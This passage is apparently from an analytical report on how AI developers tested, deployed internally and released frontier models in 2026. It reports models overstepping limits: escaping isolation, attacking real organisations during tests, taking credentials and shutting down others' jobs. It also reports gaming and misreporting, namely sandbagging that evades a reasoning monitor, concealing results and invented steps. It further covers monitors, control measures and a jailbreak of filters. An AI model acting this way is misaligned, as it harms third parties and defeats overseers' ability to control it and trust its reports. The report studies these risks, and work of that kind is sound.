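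A misconfigured router also helped the models by letting them reach internal services that AISI had meant to place behind other defences, so the models effectively started inside the network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will correct this and test future models from both inside and outside the network.

AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. This is fair to say of the models' ability, since a better harness, a larger budget or a human expert could all have improved their performance. But their chance of breaking into a real company could be lower than the result suggests, because they would first have to get in, and defenders might notice 15 hours of intrusion. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn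 of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the cyber security centre's Peter Haigh cautions that the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team, though he adds that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

The result fits OpenAI's Critical rating, particularly the part of the definition about carrying out a new attack given only a general goal. It was less useful as a warning about GPT-6 Astra, because AISI published it almost three months after the model's release. AISI did test GPT-6.2 Astra before release, from November 10 to 13, but OpenAI launched it within days.

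AISI, which spent five months building the network, had also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Both models solved it the first time the institute used it. The test was built to leave room for several generations of models, but since both passed, it can show which is stronger only by their speed and cost.

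### Models that underperform or recognise a test

All of these methods assume that the model performs as well as it can. A model might do badly on purpose so that its developer underestimates it, which researchers call *sandbagging*. To find out whether Astra could do this, OpenAI instructed it to fail some questions in a test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. If the warning threshold had been 75%, sandbagging would have moved the model from above it to below it.

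Developers hope to catch sandbagging by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. When OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol to fail questions and avoid detection, an automated monitor of its reasoning caught nearly all of the deliberate failures. With Astra, the monitor caught fewer than 11%. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

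OpenAI had instructed Astra to underperform in these experiments, so they measure its ability to do so and give no evidence that it does so unprompted. They still weaken any argument that a model is below a threshold because it scored badly. Testing a series of checkpoints offers some protection, because an unexplained drop in scores would look suspicious, but a model that underperformed from the start would show no drop. The Critical finding in cybersecurity doesn't have this weakness, because a model cannot break into a browser by underperforming.

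A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would elsewhere. This mostly affects tests of propensity. OpenAI set up situations resembling the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated its account of Astra's alignment tests to caution that an absence of failures does not show that the model will behave reliably in other settings, partly because it may know when it is being evaluated.

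Later that month, AISI announced that in its own simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The two sets of tests covered different situations, so both results may be correct, but they show that a perfect score on one test of behaviour is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

### When a test causes the harm

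Testers learn the most about a dangerous ability by removing the model's refusals, giving it good tools and letting it work for a long time. These conditions also make an accident more likely. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their maximum hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced their refusals and switched off the filters that protect its public products (OpenAI, 2026). The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but the models got out through a previously unknown flaw.

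One of them was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A policy that required tests only before public release would not have covered the prototype, even though it helped harm another company. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted it.

AISI also had an accident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in about a fifth of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the person in charge to accept it, but that person refused.

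AISI found no lasting harm, and its staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the agents had not escaped. AISI acknowledges that it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider it as models improved. It also found that faulty instructions had made the exercise look impossible in some runs, which may have pushed the agents towards more extreme methods. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

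The institute now requires its testers to justify any internet access, and it is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run. The models had no internet access throughout the Zero Energy test. This made the test safer but denied them tools and information that a real attacker would have, which is another reason to treat the result as a lower bound.

A developer therefore has to contain a new checkpoint as if it were dangerous before testing whether it is. OpenAI's rules now partly reflect this. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), models in Astra's class must pass a check of their behaviour before its staff can use them, and OpenAI has offered to recommend security controls to the outside groups that run its riskier tests.

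## Internal use as a test

A model that passes such a check goes to the developer's staff, who give it longer and messier tasks than most tests include. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. During that time, the model took reckless actions of a kind that a day of safety testing had not revealed. By the end of the six weeks, Anthropic had also found that the model was far better at hacking than its predecessors and had decided not to release it to the public.

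### One day of tests before staff got the model

Anthropic saw early signs during training that Mythos Preview would have very strong general capabilities. The system card describes these signs only in broad terms and does not say that they indicated an ability to hack. The signs worried the company enough that it changed how it introduced a new model to its staff.

With earlier models, Anthropic staff could start using a checkpoint as soon as its test results during training looked acceptable, and could immediately connect it to tools that write and run code on the company's systems. This time, Anthropic kept the first usable version away from those tools for 24 hours and let only a small group test it, because it wanted some assurance that the model would not damage its systems when used internally.

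Specialists in alignment, security and the internal workings of models ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They put the model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and in some of these they suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. They gave it a week of real requests that staff had made to earlier coding agents, and tried to get it to steal the company's model weights or most important cryptographic keys. They also looked for sandbagging and measured how much the model could work out without writing down its reasoning.

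The team found no evidence that the model had consistent harmful goals. It refused to help steal weights or keys even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. However, it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes made up steps it had not carried out or knowingly submitted a wrong proof. The team recommended going ahead with internal use, which began on February 24 after research leaders reviewed the recommendation.

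### What the review missed

Staff came to trust the model with broad access and checked on it less often than they had with earlier models. Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single test job, and it shut down similar jobs belonging to every other user, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it put internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes. Several times it obtained passwords or other credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.

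On rare occasions the model also tried to hide what it had done. It once came across the exact answer to an estimation question by a method its instructions prohibited, and reasoned that its final answer should not look too accurate. Anthropic is fairly confident that in all these cases the model was trying to finish its assigned task and had no hidden aim. The company adjusted the model's training several times in response, and found no clear case of concealment in the final version.

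The review failed at its main purpose, which was to test propensity. Its simulated conversations could not imitate very long working sessions, and a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of tasks the whole staff would bring. The one-day limit also encouraged the testers to focus on blatant failures.

Anthropic's standard audit, which consists of 2,300 simulated sessions, could also miss rare behaviours. Anthropic's monitoring found clear attempts at concealment in fewer than one in a million records of coding work. At that rate, 2,300 sessions would have only about a 0.2% chance of producing one. The audit's chance should be higher because its scenarios are meant to provoke bad behaviour, but only if they resemble the situations in which the behaviour occurs.

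Anthropic had a hint from training. In the training episodes Anthropic sampled, the model tried to get round network restrictions about 0.05% of the time and succeeded about 0.01% of the time, always to complete the task more easily. Loosely similar behaviour concerned the company at the time, but the company could not tell whether it would carry over to real work.

On every test that isolated the model's tendencies, all versions of Mythos Preview looked safer than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic still thought Mythos Preview probably posed the greater risk, because it was more capable and people gave it more to do. For example, if a new model acts recklessly half as often per task, but staff give it four times as many tasks without supervision, the number of reckless actions doubles, and each one may do more damage. A propensity test estimates how often a model behaves badly under the test's conditions,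 so it can't show how much conditions will change once staff find the model useful.

Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models, with trial runs on earlier checkpoints and more tests in the software its staff use.

### How far ahead the model was at hacking

Anthropic's testing also showed a large increase in hacking ability. With little human guidance, Mythos Preview could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write code to exploit them. On April 7, the company announced that it would offer the model only to a limited group of partners for defensive work. Its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction.

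Three measurements give very different impressions of the model's progress. For the first, Anthropic extended the Epoch index with its own benchmarks and compared its models' recent rate of improvement with the earlier rate. The recent rate was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic placed the break between the two periods.

The placement of the break affects the measured speedup. Suppose an index rises by one point a month, and then a new model scores nine points higher than one released three months earlier. Progress over those three months is three times as fast as before. But if the recent period also includes the previous six months of ordinary progress, the index has risen 15 points in nine months, about 1.7 times the old rate.

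Anthropic was also unsure of Mythos Preview's own score, because most of the hundreds of benchmarks in its index were too easy for the model and few were close to the model's level. The index could show that the model was probably above the trend, but not exactly how far above.

The other two measurements concerned hacking.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing known flaws from a description | 0.67 | 0.83 |
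| Exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser | Two successes in several hundred attempts | Reliable success |
| Different Firefox flaws it could use | One, unreliably | Four |

On CyberGym, the failure rate roughly halved, from 33% to 17%. This large improvement would not have led a forecaster to expect the change on Firefox, where the older model almost always failed. If "several hundred" means 300, a tester who gave Opus 4.6 only 50 attempts would have had about a 72% chance of seeing no success at all, yet the next model could do the task reliably. Scaling laws handle this kind of change worst, and it occurred between two successive leading models from the same company.

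The Firefox comparison has limits. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from earlier work, which Anthropic later turned into a formal test. That test left out the browser's outer layer of isolation and some other protections, so a success did not amount to taking over an ordinary user's computer. Nearly every successful run also relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed the crash reports for those flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

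A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better after the two most promising flaws were removed. According to Anthropic, Sonnet could recognise these flaws but not exploit them, so it wasted its attempts on them. Once they were gone, it explored other flaws and had more success. Its low score on the original test therefore understated its ability.

The system card gives no date for when the hacking ability first became measurable, so the warning time is impossible to calculate. If a checkpoint from January could already exploit the Firefox flaws, a direct test could have alerted the company before its staff had the model. If the ability emerged in the last weeks of training, the company could hardly have known much earlier than it did. Internal use was necessary to discover the worst behaviour, but the case does not show that it was necessary to discover the hacking ability.

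Anthropic separately admits that it discovered oversights in its capability tests late in the process. These had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do and overestimating how far it could rely on monitoring the model's written reasoning. Anthropic does not link these oversights to the hacking results. It describes one bug in its tests of AI research that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of text at once, even when they could handle a million.

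### Asking staff what the model can do

Internal use can also give evidence that a model lacks an ability. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. Mythos Preview did so well on the company's automated research tasks that the results could no longer show it was below this threshold. Anthropic based its decision about the threshold mainly on what staff saw when they used the model.

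In one of their examples, the model made four factual errors while writing a technical tutorial, and the user had to catch them even after two requests to check the facts. In another, it ran about 160 more experiments after it had finished improving a program, mostly rerunning the same code to try to get a better measurement by chance. Benchmarks with clear instructions and automatic marking tend to miss weaknesses like these.

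Staff opinions were less precise. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its tools. Early in the model's internal use, some staff credited it with major research contributions, but when the company followed up on these claims, it found that the contributions were smaller than claimed or of a different kind.

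Technical staff reported being about four times as productive on average with the model as with no AI. Anthropic estimated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because research also depends on computation. It also estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times as large. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, these figures imply that a fourfold gain speeds it up by only about 1.3 times. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how Anthropic converted productivity into progress. The company was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

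### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had a similar surprise that spring with the general-purpose model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The model could work on a problem alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave its staff limited access and, by monitoring the work, found failures that its existing tests had missed.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on OpenAI's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to submit work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. Its isolation should have prevented the submission, and earlier models had given up at that point, but after about an hour this model found a flaw in the isolation and submitted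 its work.

OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from a test of an Anthropic model that had built on the idea. The consequences were harmless and may even have helped the contest, but OpenAI could not have recalled the information if it had been dangerous.

Tests made for shorter tasks can miss this kind of persistence. If a model has a 0.1% chance of doing something unacceptable in each hour of work, a one-hour test will almost certainly miss it, but the chance of it happening at least once in a 100-hour job is about 9.5%. The real risk may grow faster, because a model that faces the same obstacle for days has time to try many ways past it. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering their instructions in long sessions.

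The company suspended access. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to keep track of its instructions, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. Earlier controls had mostly judged one action at a time, and the model had sometimes combined steps that looked acceptable to reach a result that nobody would have approved.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This evidence is useful but limited, because the company had designed the safeguards with the same incidents in mind. Better evidence is that, after restoring limited access, OpenAI saw no serious attempt to get round the safeguards in the several weeks before its July 2026 account.

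### A review at each stage

In November 2026, OpenAI described a more general system in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. The company also wants frontier training to have a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risks. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities keep appearing.

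The first two stages differ mainly in what the model can access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the policy, explains that frontier models in training have no live internet connection and run behind several layers of isolation. Once a model is in internal use, staff can connect it to the internet and to the company's chat system, code and other internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring.

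Failures have occurred even at the research stage. On September 20, a model still in training gained limited internet access through a misconfigured network, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since built a control that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

Stricter isolation makes research safer, but it leaves reviewers with less evidence about how the model will behave when it has access to real systems. They have to approve internal use before they can observe it. It would help to start gradually, with few users and few connections, as OpenAI did when it restored access to its long-running model.

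Tests before internal use remain worthwhile. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes a study of models that often reason about what they are expected to do in a test. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect if they behaved well only when they thought they were being watched. Models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so the tests helped in comparing models, although they gave a poor estimate of how often a given model would misbehave.

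### Internal use is also exposure

Critics object that a developer who learns that a model is dangerous by using it has already taken the risk. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the Hugging Face break-in to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people on the ground. The article also warns that employees might misuse an unrestricted model, and that a model might quietly distort the research behind its successors. Anthropic reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code.

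Mythos Preview had wide access inside Anthropic. The company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) explains that staff used the model in research, training, security and the safeguards for other models, sometimes without frequent human involvement. The model could not manage access controls, but Anthropic concluded that it still had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company assessed, so limits on access could not rule any of them out. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models. It had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and judged that the same standard of work would not be good enough for more capable models.

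People outside the core staff can reach an unreleased model too. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*, a Russian news report from August 2026, says that several contractors exploited a weakness to access models including Mythos Preview. Anthropic learned of this in April. The report also says that a setting meant only for employees had switched off the biological-weapons filters on the platforms where contractors rate answers, affecting about 133 million conversations over 11 months. The setting also switched off logging, so the company had to search the raw conversations. It found no clear malicious use, but admitted that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely.

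Defenders of internal use have a good reply to part of this objection, which is that somebody must eventually use a model for real work, and a small, monitored group is safer than millions of strangers. Both Anthropic and OpenAI changed their models after internal incidents, before giving wider access. OpenAI also withdrew its long-running model, although staff valued it and no law required the withdrawal. But the argument depends on good monitoring, and the failure on the contractor platforms lasted for most of a year. The benefit is also smaller when the main danger is theft of the weights or an attack by the model itself, since restricting the number of users does little to prevent either. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes OpenAI acknowledging that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models become more capable.

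Outsiders also learn little about internal use while it is happening. Anthropic published its account of Mythos Preview six weeks after staff began using the model. According to Transformer, OpenAI disclosed the GitHub submission at least ten weeks after it happened. California's SB 53 requires summaries, but these go privately to a state office, where one adviser reviews them. An earlier version of the bill would have made them public, but companies opposed this. The law sets no minimum standard for the safety practices the summaries describe, and even the Hugging Face break-in may not have met its definition of a reportable incident.

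Some outside assessors have begun to examine internal models directly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally. The pilot ran from February 16 to March 16, overlapping with the first three weeks of staff access to Mythos Preview, which was not yet publicly known. METR argues in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that repeating such company-wide assessments is a more promising way to judge misalignment than examining one model when it is released.

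OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors go further by covering training as well as internal use. Apollo Research, for example, will have a team of six working inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give assessors the same access as employees. Under the agreements, assessors will see only some of what employees can see.

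### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report let outsiders check the company's judgment about models in internal use. The report's analysis of misalignment focused mainly on two models, one of which was an unreleased system called Model 2. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, identifies Model 2 as Anthropic's most capable model that July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

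In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this more to the limits of the models' abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

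A record of internal use without catastrophe is weak evidence about the next, more capable model if a company's current models are safe mainly because they are not yet capable enough to cause one. The record also depends on the company's monitoring, which the reviewers doubted.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and did not check the underlying records. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

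METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. Anthropic gave it a private version of the risk report and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

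Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises the investigation behind this judgment. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. In April, Anthropic had attributed the upward bend in its index at Mythos Preview to human research. METR's estimate also covers later models, so it does not disprove that explanation. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could interpret Mythos Preview as a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models made that interpretation much harder to defend.

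## Staged release and what it reveals

A developer has few staff, and most of them mean well, so their use of a model gives little evidence about what strangers would do with it. A developer can gather that evidence gradually by releasing a smaller version first, starting with selected users, or holding back some functions. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by size in 2019. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly staged releases by user and by function, and the US government forced one withdrawal and requested one delay.

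| Way of staging | What the developer can observe | What would justify the next step | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| By model size | How people use and misuse the smaller versions | Little misuse so far, and little extra harmful ability in the next size | Publication of the weights |
| By group of users | What selected people achieve with the full model | Safeguards that hold against strangers, or defenders who have had time to prepare | Anything the users have learned or leaked |
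| By function | How people use the open functions and try to reach the blocked ones | Few serious bypasses, and filters that can separate harmful requests from harmless ones | Help that the model has already given |

### GPT-2 in four sizes

GPT-2 could continue a passage in coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in email or fill social media with abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company released the model in stages, starting with a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019. A version with 355 million parameters followed in May, one with 774 million in August and one with 1.5 billion in November.

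OpenAI had all four versions from the start and could test the largest directly, but it needed the staged release to learn how people would behave. Anyone could download the published weights and run them privately, so OpenAI had to look for misuse by watching forums and websites with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements.

The monitoring found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring mainly reveals amateurs and moderately skilled programmers. Groups working for states are much harder to observe, and were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse the model.

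Outside partners studied the larger versions. At Cornell University, Kreps and McCain picked the most readable of the model's fake news stories and showed them to people. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. They found stories from the two larger versions credible around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the result for real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up without hand-picked stories also found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. By this measure, releasing the 774-million version in August added more risk than releasing the largest version in November, which added little.

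A simple detector of machine-written text was right 88% of the time on the smallest version's output and 74% on the largest's, where guessing would have scored 50%. OpenAI then built a better detector that reached about 95% on the largest version. Even that accuracy gives weak protection if fakes are rare. If 100 of 10,000 posts are fake and the detector is wrong about 5% of both kinds, it flags 95 fakes and 495 genuine posts.

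A detector trained on one version's text could also be less accurate on a larger version's. One that OpenAI trained on the smallest version's text was about 99% accurate on that text but only 79% accurate on the largest version's. Training on the largest version's text raised accuracy on that text to 96%. Defenders who had only the early, small release would therefore have built detectors that worked less well on later releases. OpenAI partly addressed this in May by publishing text samples from all four versions.

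Zellers and colleagues, critics who had built a fake-news generator called GROVER, went further on similar evidence and argued that developers should release large generators because these were the best detectors of their own output. OpenAI's results only partly support this. Its best detector used a different kind of model, which outperformed a GPT-2 of the same size but still had to be trained on GPT-2's text.

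Other critics doubted that withholding GPT-2 could work. In August 2019, two researchers at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that others could make one. A student in Munich also replicated GPT-2 but decided against publishing after talking to researchers. OpenAI conceded that secrecy would no longer work, because it had already described the model and released smaller versions.

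The episode is limited evidence about larger models. Each version was two to three times the size of the one before, and even the smaller ones could cause the feared harm to some extent. Under those conditions, experience with one size is a reasonable guide to the next, but it would not be for an ability that small models lack completely.

The lack of misuse may also have had a temporary cause. In 2019 it was difficult to get GPT-2 to produce convincing messages without close human supervision. A larger model or a simple app could remove that obstacle, and Solaiman and colleagues expected the skill needed for misuse to fall. By 2026 OpenAI no longer relied on model size to stage its releases, and it put all three sizes of GPT-5.6 into the same limited preview.

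### Mythos Preview and its first 200 organisations

Anthropic staged the release of Mythos Preview by limiting who could use it. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, it gave the model to a group of large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, according to Anthropic. These users were meant to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

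Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Benchmarks had left unclear whether Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws or only at exploiting them. Mozilla's results suggest it was better at both, although the company may also have searched harder the second time.

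Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The scan found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as serious, so the model's severity ratings were often too high. If the 62.4% rate holds for all 6,202, nearly 3,900 are serious.

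The most useful discovery was that maintainers could not repair flaws as fast as Anthropic reported them. A hacking benchmark ends when the model finds or exploits a flaw, but somebody then has to check the report, write a repair and get users to install it. By May 22 Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious open-source flaws, and they had repaired 75. A repair took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. This information helps a developer decide how long defenders need before a wider release, and tests of the model alone could not have provided it.

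On June 2, Anthropic widened access to include about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet security requirements first, and for most of them Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company argued that defenders had to hurry because many rivals would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. It did not present the expansion as the result of passing a safety test.

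On the same day, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards good enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. One week later it released Fable 5 to the public. Outside groups had by then spent weeks attacking Fable's safeguards, so work on them must have been well advanced on June 2, but the announcement gave the public little idea of how close a general release was.

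### Disputed results

Outsiders have had trouble checking what Glasswing achieved. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic's first agreements with partners included confidentiality terms, which it loosened in May. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" about the early data and objected that Anthropic had withheld the details.

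The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives Anthropic's count of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, based on a survey of some of the partners. By contrast, Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's public ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Of the ledger's 7,349 entries in early November, Garrity counted 5,276 as real and distinct flaws, 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. Only 217 had a public fix.

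That 217 is too low as a count of everything Glasswing repaired, since Mozilla alone fixed more flaws than that in Firefox. But it is bad news for open-source software. In May, Anthropic said repairs were few partly because maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before a flaw becomes public. That period ended in August for flaws reported by May. Between September and November, the ledger gained 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes.

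Garrity also questioned Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings were correct. The ledger gives almost exactly that rate if duplicates count as correct, and 72% if they don't. The higher figure better reflects the model's skill, but the lower one matters more to a maintainer who has to read the same report twice.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed by November 6, 19 described no vulnerability and six were confirmed as minor vulnerabilities. That confirmation rate is much lower than the 90.6% from reviewers in May. Few flaws remain in such heavily checked software, so false alarms make up a larger share of any list of reports. Anthropic had also begun sending some maintainers unverified reports in bulk, at their request.

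### Holding back functions

Anthropic used filters to withhold advanced hacking capabilities from users of Fable 5, and reserved them for selected users of Mythos 5. Similarly, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable with a filter that covered a very broad range of biology, then worked on narrowing it. The alternative was to hold back the whole model until the filter was more precise.

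In October, Anthropic divided its access for security professionals into three levels. The Hacker News reports results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks. For ordinary users, the filters blocked every task at the first prompt. With "Defense Access", for work such as analysing malicious software, they blocked 46. With "Red Team Access", for people authorised to attack systems as a test, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of them, the same number as with no safeguards. At that level, safety on tasks like these depends on choosing the right people and monitoring them. The third level, for a few organisations authorised to test safety systems, has even fewer safeguards.

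OpenAI used the same approach in September 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, its first model rated Critical, and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It planned to expand access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue, but its announcement included no date or test result that would trigger the expansion. For accounts that OpenAI considered risky, the model refused a wider range of requests.

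Some of the hacking scores OpenAI published for Astra came from the model with Daybreak Blue access, so ordinary customers could not have reproduced them. But they could show how often the safeguards interrupted harmless work. OpenAI expected this to happen more often than it wanted, even on some tasks unrelated to security.

They could also show how the model behaved on a far wider range of work than the company's own. OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of Astra with tools. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the monitor had raised about half as many serious flags for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra can sometimes evade such monitors, a small number of flags on customers' use would be weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seems.

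### The government's limits in the summer of 2026

The US government changed the timing of two releases that summer, the first being Anthropic's release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 12, three days after the launch, the government barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

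The evidence concerned a gap in the safeguards more than a newly discovered ability. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter that gave no specific details of the security concern. It also describes verbal evidence of one narrow *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The company traced this evidence to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

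Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak revealed no capability unique to the model. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit code, including the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. This is the right comparison, because a jailbreak adds little danger if people can get the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic wanted to redeploy the model, so it had an interest in this conclusion. Officials who saw a bypass three days after launch also could not know how far it might extend.

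Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. According to the company, the government's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it became unavailable. Defenders were without their most capable tool for much of that time.

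In the second intervention, the US government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before its launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such advance request to an American AI company. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On June 26, OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies that the government had approved.

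Most of the public evidence about the model's abilities came from OpenAI. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the largest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI therefore placed it below the Critical level. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) says government officials believed the delay would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

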